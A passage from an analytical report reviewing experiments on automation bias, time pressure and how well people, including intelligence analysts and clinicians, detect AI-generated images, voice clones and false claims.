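Their account implies that improving a system can make each remaining error more likely to get through. An operator who receives 100 outputs a day from a system that is wrong once in 10 outputs, at random, encounters about ten errors a day. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, the operator has a 90% chance of encountering no errors on the first day and a 37% chance of encountering none in the first ten days.

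Checking also becomes less rewarding. If a check takes two minutes and never misses an error, the operator of the less reliable system finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. With the more reliable system, finding one takes about 33 hours. Few people would keep checking at that rate, and a manager might well tell them to stop.

The more reliable system is still much safer overall. Suppose the operator of the less reliable system catches 80% of its errors, and the operator of the more reliable one catches only 10%. In 1,000 outputs, the less reliable system makes 100 errors, and 20 get through. The more reliable system makes one error, which has a 90% chance of getting through. An organisation that compared only the share of errors caught would choose the less safe system.

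A system's good record is dangerous because it can lead people to remove other safeguards or let the system trigger more serious actions. The record also reflects only how often ordinary mistakes have occurred so far. An adversary who gets a forgery into a trusted system can choose its timing and subject, and it will reach an operator who may not have seen an error for weeks.

Experiments suggest that the consistency of a system's reliability matters as well as its average error rate. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while they did two other tasks. Participants missed many more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

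### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

All these experiments used automation that gave short messages or signals, but Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

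Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The second pair of figures averages all six cases, although only three contained errors. The errors did a lot of harm, but if they did not affect the other three cases, physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. One reason may be that some physicians never read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted it.

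No group worked without AI advice, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, also measured accuracy without AI support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct support made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

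*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, but the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

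The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of AI is more misleading. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, whereas the physicians chose whether to consult one. The physicians also knew they were using ChatGPT, and their training had covered its weaknesses.

Both teams also inserted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a working product. The same problem occurs in practice, though the evidence is less alarming. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth the error led to unnecessary drugs.

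### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave see it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether instead of making a particular error. Their three experiments at the Wharton School involved 1,372 people.

Participants answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always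 with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right, and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. People with a chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among people without one.

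The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach unaided, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many who "followed" the chatbot may therefore have reached the same answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of these puzzles, so if it made no difference to the rest, accuracy where they did consult it probably fell by about 27 percentage points.

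The data also don't fully support the word "surrender". Shaw and Nave recorded participants' answers but not how they reached them, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would look the same in the results as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

The effect was hard to remove. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle did not remove it. In the third, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without the payment and feedback. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

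### Whether fluent prose makes it worse

People followed Skitka's monitoring aid and the false fire warning most of the time, even though neither used persuasive writing. Automation bias can therefore occur without fluent prose, but fluent prose could still strengthen it. The physician trial could not measure what fluency added because both groups received advice from the same chatbot, although NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial refers to a "fluency trap". Shaw and Nave list fluency as a likely influence but did not vary it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls such an effect plausible and notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly.

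A direct test of whether presentation affects trust would show some people a set of claims as one-line labels and others the same claims as polished paragraphs. Mark Steyvers and colleagues ran a similar test in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) and found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Length is not the same as fluency, but the result suggests that presentation alone can raise trust.

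Prose also takes more work to check than a radar label, because a label contains one claim and a summary of an intelligence file may contain fifteen. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole summary is correct is about 74% (0.98^15). A reader who checks three claims and finds them correct has learned little about the other twelve. For operators, the difficulty of checking may matter more than any persuasive effect of good writing.

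### Whether following the machine is a mistake at all

One objection to this research is that "bias" is the wrong word. If a machine is right more often than the person using it, following it is sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results give the objection some support. In their first experiment, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged across those it got right and those it got wrong, while people without it solved 45.8%. Skitka's students also did better overall with their aid.

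Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to misunderstand why people make these errors, and so to choose training or new procedures that do not address all the causes. An operator who has learned that a silent alarm nearly always means safety has good evidence for trusting the silence, even if the alarm has failed.

A simple calculation strengthens the objection. Suppose an operator answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right nine times in ten. If the operator disagrees with a system that is wrong once in ten outputs, the two are equally likely to be right. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, the operator is wrong in more than 99% of disagreements and would do very well by always siding with the machine.

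This is a good reason not to overrule a reliable machine on instinct, but it doesn't settle whether to check its answers. Out of 1,000 outputs from the more reliable system, the operator would disagree with about 101, and those would include the one real error nine times in ten. Checking only the disagreements would take about a tenth of the work of checking everything and still catch most errors. This works only if the operator forms a view before accepting the machine's answer, and people who use the answer as a shortcut skip that step.

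Skitka's students gained nothing measurable from not checking the gauges. Those with the automated aid steered no better than those without it, and they reported just as much effort. They knew the gauges were always right, so checking them would have settled any doubt.

Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on how it will be used. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a reliable check takes two minutes, catching one error takes about 33 hours of checking on average. That work is worthwhile if an undetected error would do more harm than losing those hours. Many routine summaries would not meet that standard, but a report that could send an armed boarding party onto a Chinese ship easily would.

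## How well people tell fabricated material from real

An operator checking a suspicious photograph or recording often starts by looking or listening more closely. Researchers have tested how well this works by asking people to sort a mix of real and generated items. The share of right answers can be misleading, because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake without distinguishing fake from real. Many researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly to study how people pick out a real echo on a noisy radar screen.

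### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that they call fake. The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve for fakes and another for real items, with a higher average for fakes. The viewer says "fake" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

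Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the viewer has put the threshold:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A person who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of real items has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A more suspicious colleague who catches 93% of fakes but wrongly flags 31% of real items also has a d′ of 2, with a c of −0.5. The two are equally good at telling fake items from real ones, but the colleague needs less evidence before saying "fake". Someone who says "fake" 84% of the time, whether the item is real or fake, has a d′ of 0.

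### American intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues, a team from Northwestern University and the US National Security Agency, ran the most relevant experiment on professionals. They tested 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online training session and then judged 40 more, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. About half of the images were real photographs. The rest came from image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and most were paired with a real photograph of a similar scene.

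During the session, an expert showed the analysts 50 generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out five kinds of clue: malformed bodies, waxy or over-polished textures, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and scenes that made no social or historical sense. One analyst later explained a verdict by commenting, "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

Before the training, the analysts answered correctly about 72% of the time. Working in intelligence gave them no visible advantage, since members of the public did about as well in an earlier online experiment, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). That experiment used a larger pool of images that included the analysts' set.

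Kamali and colleagues report that the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall, with gains of 14 points on real photographs and 4 points on generated images. The gain on real photographs would be encouraging, because earlier training had often made people more suspicious of them as well as of generated images.

But the 9-point figure probably overstates the gain. One group of analysts judged image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The regression results imply that the first group improved from about 72% to 73%, and the second from about 68% to 78%. The reported 9 points is the difference between these two gains. Since both groups had the same training, subtracting one gain from the other removes most of the training's effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between set B and the easier set A.

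Averaging the two gains cancels out that difference and gives an improvement of about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives about 3 points on real photographs and 8 on generated ones, the reverse of the published pattern. The problem also affects the reported 40-point gain on portraits, which would be surprisingly large for half an hour of slides.

The signal detection results avoid this problem because Kamali and colleagues averaged them across both groups. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The criterion fell by 0.12, a slight shift towards saying "fake" that could easily be due to chance. A gain mainly on real photographs would have shifted it towards saying "real".

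The analysts improved, but practice may explain part of the improvement, since no group judged a second set of images without training. Nobody retested them days or weeks later. They could look at each image for as long as they liked within a half-hour block, and took 27 seconds on average. Every image showed people, whereas much military imagery shows vehicles, buildings or terrain. The image generators dated from 2024, so newer ones may not make the mistakes the analysts learned to look for.

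### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Before training, the group that began with set A called 78% of the generated images and 33% of the real ones fake. Z(0.78) is 0.77 and Z(0.33) is −0.44, so d′ is about 1.21. The criterion is about −0.17, which indicates a slight bias toward answering "fake".

How far to believe such a verdict depends on the base rate of fakes. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct is

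hb ÷ [hb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose these analysts staff a watch floor, where a headquarters monitors incoming reports around the clock, and receive a thousand images, ten of them fake. They would catch about eight of the fakes but also call 327 of the 990 real images fake, so only about 2% of their "fake" verdicts would be correct. If 100 of the thousand images were fake, they would catch 78 and wrongly flag 297 real ones, so about 21% of their "fake" verdicts would be correct. In an experiment where half of the images were fake, 70% of the same analysts' "fake" verdicts would be correct.

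If checking a flagged image by other means takes ten minutes, the watch floor with ten fakes needs about 56 hours of work to confirm eight of them, and it still misses the other two. Discarding every flagged image instead would lose a third of the genuine pictures. The staff would most likely soon stop taking the flags seriously.

Asking the analysts to say "fake" only when they are very sure would not help much. If they cut their false alarm rate to 1% with the same sensitivity, their hit rate would fall to about 13%. They would catch one or two of the ten fakes, and about 88% of their flags would still be wrong. Their d′ would have to be about 3.2 for half of their flags to be right while they still caught 78% of fakes, and training that adds 0.36 would leave them far below that level.

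Staff may drift towards this stricter standard without being asked. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If rarity has a similar effect on spotting fakes, a real watch floor would have fewer false alarms and miss more fakes than this calculation suggests.

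Close inspection is more useful when staff already have a reason for doubt. A "fake" verdict from these analysts multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 0.78 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.4, whatever the base rate. If a routine image from a trusted source has a 1% chance of being fake, the verdict raises that to only about 2%, but if staff give a dramatic picture from an unknown account a 50% chance, it raises that to 70%. A watch officer short of time should save visual inspection for items that are already suspicious or that could lead to serious action.

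### Newer image generators

The 2024 images may be easier to tell from real ones than what operators face now. *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) tested 200 people, mostly from universities, on ordinary scenes from two freely available generators. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) had 165 people judge portraits from version 7 of Midjourney. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kind of photographs people submit in legal disputes, such as those of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The d′ values below are approximate because they come from each group's average rates.

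| Experiment | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moeßner and Adel | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Kamali and colleagues, one group before training | 78% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |

Pavão's participants were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, so participants faced carefully chosen fakes. This makes the experiment a fair test of a forger's work, since a forger can also discard failures, but a poor guide to how well people detect the average generated picture. Even in this difficult set, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

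The experiments used different pictures and participants, so the table cannot show how much of the decline is due to better generators. Tan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 200 descriptions to six generators. Their participants caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An operator's chance of catching a forgery therefore depends heavily on which program made it.

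Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% detection rate for Gemini images indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too pessimistic. Their participants also called 35.8% of real photographs fake, so people guessing "fake" at that rate would have caught only 35.8% of the Gemini images. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.33, which is poor but above the chance level of zero. If 1% of the images on a watch floor were fakes of this quality, a "fake" verdict would raise the probability that an image was fake from 1% to only about 1.4%.

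How readily participants called an image fake also depended on its subject. They called 51% of real receipts fake, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal in a photograph of cheap printed paper. With pictures of damaged electronics, they were more likely to accept a fake (43%) than to reject a real image (31%). Receipts are probably the closest match in these experiments to a photographed cargo manifest. If analysts react in the same way, they may reject genuine documents for looking untidy.

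In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements, far more than any experiment in the table collected. The judgements came from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. Players did better with pictures of people (65%) than with landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues thought their results probably already overestimated people's ability in 2025.

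### Voices

Voice clones, which copy a particular person's speech, are at least as hard to spot as most generated pictures. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In one test, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

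In a separate test, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely said this about two different people with similar voices. An officer who accepts a telephone order because the voice sounds like the commander's relies on the quality that clones copy best. The listeners did not know that some of the voices were artificial, and a warning might have made them more careful.

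Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a fake voice. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 papers on telling fake voices from real ones and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of the exceptions, participants heard a clone of a professor's voice that they knew, and recognised it as fake only 37% of the time.

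In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (September 2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues reported that listeners did even worse with voice clones. In one experiment, 50 British listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a d′ of 0.10, which could be chance. Another 50 listeners were much better at telling real voices from artificial ones that did not copy a particular person, with a d′ of 1.30. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, both real and artificial, which may have taken away useful clues.

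Listeners heard the same real recordings in both experiments. They called 81% of them human when the artificial voices were easier to detect, but only 62% when the artificial voices were clones. Convincing fakes seem to have made people doubt genuine voices. An adversary could exploit this by sending an intelligence staff enough good forgeries that it begins to reject real intercepts, even if it believes none of the forgeries.

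*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.5% accuracy on staged scam calls, which is worse than guessing, but this is weak evidence. The study had only 22 listeners and four voices, two human and two artificial. It also reports a d′ of about zero, although accuracy that far below 50% on an even mix should produce a clearly negative value. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites better-supported accuracy figures of about 60%, from Barrington and colleagues, and 73%, from a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners improved only slightly after hearing examples of fakes.

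### Satellite and aerial images

There seems to be no good study of how well people recognise fake satellite images. This is a serious gap, because satellite images are among the main kinds of evidence military analysts use.

There are two small tests, both by people mainly interested in generating the images. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) asked four people to label 836 overhead pictures of places such as urban neighbourhoods as real or fake. The participants accepted 57% of the fakes from the best method and 75% of the real pictures as real, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The pictures were only 256 pixels wide, and the generator is now old. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as fooling "the untrained human eye".

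The other test used satellite radar images, which show how the ground reflects radio waves and look strange to most people. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) describes a program that generates such images and reports a test in which 24 people, only two of them expert interpreters, each judged 12 pictures. The experts took about 35% of the generated images for real and 33% of the real images for generated. The paper concludes that the program approaches the limits of human discrimination, but the experts did better than guessing, which would have made the two percentages add up to about 100 rather than 68. With the planned mix of images, the two experts judged only about six real pictures between them, so the 33% represents two mistakes.

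Results from pictures of people probably don't transfer to satellite images. Before their training, the American analysts mentioned anatomy in 58% of their written comments, and a satellite image of an airfield shows no hands or teeth. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) makes the same point about software that detects fake faces from cues such as blinking and skin texture. But an imagery analyst who knows the airfield well might notice that a taxiway has moved or that a shadow falls the wrong way for the time of day. No experiment has measured how much this knowledge helps.

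A forger can also alter a genuine image, for example by removing one ship from a pier. This may be more effective than generating a whole scene, since everything else will match what the analyst remembers. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) describes a first collection of such images, with 30 altered and 30 authentic, created because existing collections were unsuited to testing whether software can find the altered area. The collection is meant for developing software, but researchers could also use it to test analysts.

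Tools for fabricating images are already easy to use. According to the specialist site Geoawesome, Google added an image generator to Google Earth in July 2026 and withdrew it within a day, after users made plausible scenes of attacks and disasters.

### Text and false claims

People also find it hard to tell whether a machine wrote a text. Tan and colleagues cite a large study by Joel Frank and colleagues, who tested people in several countries on images, audio and text. Participants often did no better than chance and tended to believe people had made the generated items. Pavão cites similarly weak results from an experiment with excerpts from German theses.

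An operator reading a written report, however, usually needs to judge whether its claims are true, not whether a machine wrote them. Suppose a language model writes summaries containing 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. A reader who could identify machine-written prose perfectly would flag all 1,000. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate for false claims would both be 100%, so the flags would not help distinguish false claims from true ones. The same reader would pass every false claim that a person had written, including most of the errors in the West Midlands Police report.

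Training in spotting generated pictures doesn't help people spot false text. A generated picture can contain a visible mistake, such as a hand with six fingers, but a false sentence about a ship's cargo may have no visible flaw. A reader has to compare it with something else, such as the manifest, another report or their own knowledge.

Sensitivity to false claims (d′) depends on what the reader knows about the subject. A keen West Ham supporter might have noticed immediately that the match against Maccabi Tel Aviv was invented. For a police officer with no interest in football, d′ for that sentence was probably close to zero, however carefully the officer read it. An average score across many claims would hide these differences.

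Background knowledge sometimes helps people recognize generated pictures too. One of Tan's generated images showed burnt toast served beside fresh diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food like that, while all four AI models in the same study classified it as real. A false claim in a report often passes this kind of test, because a language model that generates a false cargo for a ship tends to produce a plausible one.

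The base-rate calculation also applies to written claims. If one claim in 100 is false and a reader doubts a third of the true ones, nearly all of the reader's doubts will be mistaken. But readers can often check a written claim against a source. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the invented match with almost no risk of a false alarm. No one in these experiments told real from fake nearly that well by looking at pictures.

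## What time pressure changes

Time pressure has three separate effects. Operators have less time to spot a flaw in an item and less time to compare it with other sources, and they may change how much they rely on the machine. An operator with 60 other items waiting may not look up a football fixture or examine a photograph, even though each takes less than a minute. There is good evidence that hurry makes flaws harder to see, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly the time for checking runs out, but experiments on reliance have produced conflicting results.

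### Less time to see the flaw

The online experiment in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* also tested how long people need to look at an image. After the first five images, the website randomly assigned each participant 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or unlimited time, to view the next one, and told them the limit in advance. The results on viewing time come from the project's main phase, which had about 37,600 participants, and exclude images that more than 90% of participants identified correctly.

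Participants recognised 72% of the generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after 20. Their accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then stopped improving. These figures give a d′ of about 1.2 at one second, 1.5 at five and 1.7 at 20. Increasing the time from one second to five added about 0.3, almost as much as the half-hour training session added for the American intelligence analysts. The next 15 seconds added less than 0.2.

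A watch officer who can spend five seconds on a picture gets most of the accuracy that looking can provide. But if one image in 100 is fake, an image the officer judges to be fake has only about a 2.5% chance of being fake after a one-second look and 3.5% after a 20-second look.

Extra time improved detection of some images much more than the average. Only 27% of participants recognised one generated picture as fake after one second, compared with 70% after 20 seconds. Extra time helped most with objects that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings, because these are often away from the main subject. The share of generated images on which participants did no better than guessing fell from 43% with one second to 17% with 20 seconds, and unlimited time did not reduce it further.

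These participants had no other task and knew that some of the images were fake. An operator who is also answering a telephone would probably do worse in the same time.

Time pressure also affects where people look. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They used a mouse to move a small window across each image, which let the researchers record how much of it they uncovered. The group given ten seconds per bag answered correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the group given five seconds.

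In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the picture. Participants with ten seconds were equally likely to find a weapon inside and outside that quarter. Those with five seconds were about five percentage points less likely to find a weapon outside it. If imagery analysts behave the same way, they are most likely to miss a forger's alteration in a part of the scene where they rarely find anything.

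The hurried group also became more willing to say that a bag was safe. This may be partly because running out of time counted as a "safe" answer. Real procedures have defaults too. If a headquarters forwards every report that nobody objects to, it treats any report that nobody had time to judge as genuine. The Navy's 1991 manual had the opposite default, which was to assume an enemy.

The evidence on written material is weaker. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people whether fragments of news came from a human or a machine, and whether the news was real or fake. They divided the 2,438 judgements at the median response time, 34 seconds. The faster judgements were right about origin 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the slower ones. On whether the news was real, the faster judgements were right 67.3% of the time and the slower ones 74.1%.

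Loth and colleagues describe the 47.8% as below chance, but with about 1,200 judgements, a result that close to 50% could easily be luck. They rightly call the whole comparison exploratory. Nobody imposed a time limit, so participants who cared least may have been quicker and less accurate. Some texts may also have been quicker to read and harder to classify. The result fits the idea that people judge text less well when they hurry, but it can't show that more time would have helped the same people.

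### Less time to check other sources

Time pressure probably does the most damage to independent verification, because verifying an item takes minutes rather than seconds. Suppose a headquarters receives 60 items an hour and has three reviewers, who each need ten minutes for a full check. Together they can check 18 items an hour, so the other 42, or 70%, go through unchecked.

These numbers are only an illustration, but ten minutes is not excessive. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven experienced German analysts answered questions about 50 news articles with no time limit. They took three hours and 49 minutes on average, or about four and a half minutes per article, and they only had to use the articles, not establish whether each was genuine.

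Checking all 60 items would take ten reviewers. If new software doubled the flow to 120 items an hour, the original three reviewers would leave 85% unchecked, even working as quickly and carefully as before.

If the three reviewers choose items at random and never make a mistake, they catch 30% of the fabrications. Spending three minutes on every item instead would catch more, as long as the short check finds more than 30% of what a full check finds. Three minutes is plenty of time to check a fixture list, but may be too little to obtain a ship's manifest from another command.

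They could also use a quick look to decide which items to check fully. At the American analysts' pace of 27 seconds per image, the reviewers could look at 60 images in 27 minutes, leaving enough of their combined three hours for about 15 full checks. If one image in 100 is fake and the reviewers match one untrained group's hit rate of 78% and false-alarm rate of 33%, they would flag about 20 of the 60 and have time to check three-quarters of those. They would catch about 59% of the fakes, nearly twice as many as if they chose which images to check at random.

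Visual inspection can therefore help reviewers choose which items to check further, even when it is a poor way to judge whether they are real. For text, reviewers would have to choose by other criteria, such as how much harm a false claim would cause.

This arithmetic holds only if reviewers work as well late in a shift as at the start. Loth and colleagues found that participants judged fake news correctly 71.2% of the time in their first ten answers, but only 60.9% in answers 21 to 30. Their ability to recognise machine-written text stayed about the same. However, participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figure comes from a few unusually persistent people, and the researchers present the decline only as a trend to test.

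### Whether hurried people rely more on the machine

Accepting a machine's answer takes a second or two, however long it would take to check. People in a hurry would probably accept more answers, and some experiments have found that they do. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when it was unreliable.

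A related experiment by Rice and Keller suggests how time pressure can help. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, participants with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried participants tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Rice's work with *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), which it cites as finding less reliance under time pressure. Rieger and Manzey's main results are more complicated. Participants had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. When the aid was set to advise them before they looked, the shorter limit reduced accuracy both with and without the aid. When it was set to advise them afterwards, the shorter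 limit reduced accuracy only among participants working without it.

The result with early advice is hard to reconcile with a large rise in reliance. If hurried participants had relied much more on a highly reliable aid, it should have prevented some of the loss. The result with late advice could mean that they did rely on the aid, to make up for what they had not had time to see. Unlike in Rice's study, time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and participants using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

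Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) read the same study differently. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, they cite it as an example of people agreeing with many incorrect recommendations, and conclude that time pressure may increase over-reliance. The study is therefore weak support for the simple claim that hurried people trust machines less. The 2021 luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues is clearer. They gave participants an aid that was right 85% of the time, and found no sign that those with five seconds depended on it more than those with ten.

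*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance more directly. Participants played doctors and chose one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens, using a set of rules that linked symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an adequate but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

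In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, over-reliance rose only from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who had already completed a timed block kept working quickly in later blocks without a timer, which made those blocks a poor comparison.

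In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked either with a timer throughout or without one. Over-reliance was 41% without the timer and 59% with it. The recommended time was 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer, so even mild pressure had a considerable effect. Accepting an inferior medicine was sometimes reasonable, since it still treated the alien and participants could confirm that quickly.

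| Second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI (1 = always the best medicine) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score with an immediate AI recommendation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Seconds per puzzle with the recommendation | 76 | 41 |
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 41% | 59% |

Time pressure lowered people's scores by 0.15 without the AI, but by only 0.03 with it. People who had the AI also worked almost twice as fast under time pressure, so they earned about 65 points an hour instead of 36. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes do. At these rates, a person working against the clock would accept about 21 flawed recommendations an hour, compared with eight for someone without a timer. In the puzzles, a wrong medicine scored zero, but a false report can cause harm that no number of correct reports makes up for.

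People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. Swaroop and colleagues classified participants by how much they over-relied in the first half. Under time pressure, the less reliant group scored higher in the second half than either the AI or people working without it. The more reliant group did not, so an average rate of over-reliance describes neither group well.

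### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of these experiments tested novices, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

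The researchers counted a judgement as automation bias when a pathologist first gave an estimate on the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold, then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), equally often with and without the countdown. In another 29 cases, the AI's estimate led the pathologist to correct a mistake.

The 7% figure understates how often wrong AI advice swayed pathologists who had been right, because the 560 judgements include all those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. However, experts often give a different estimate when they see the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

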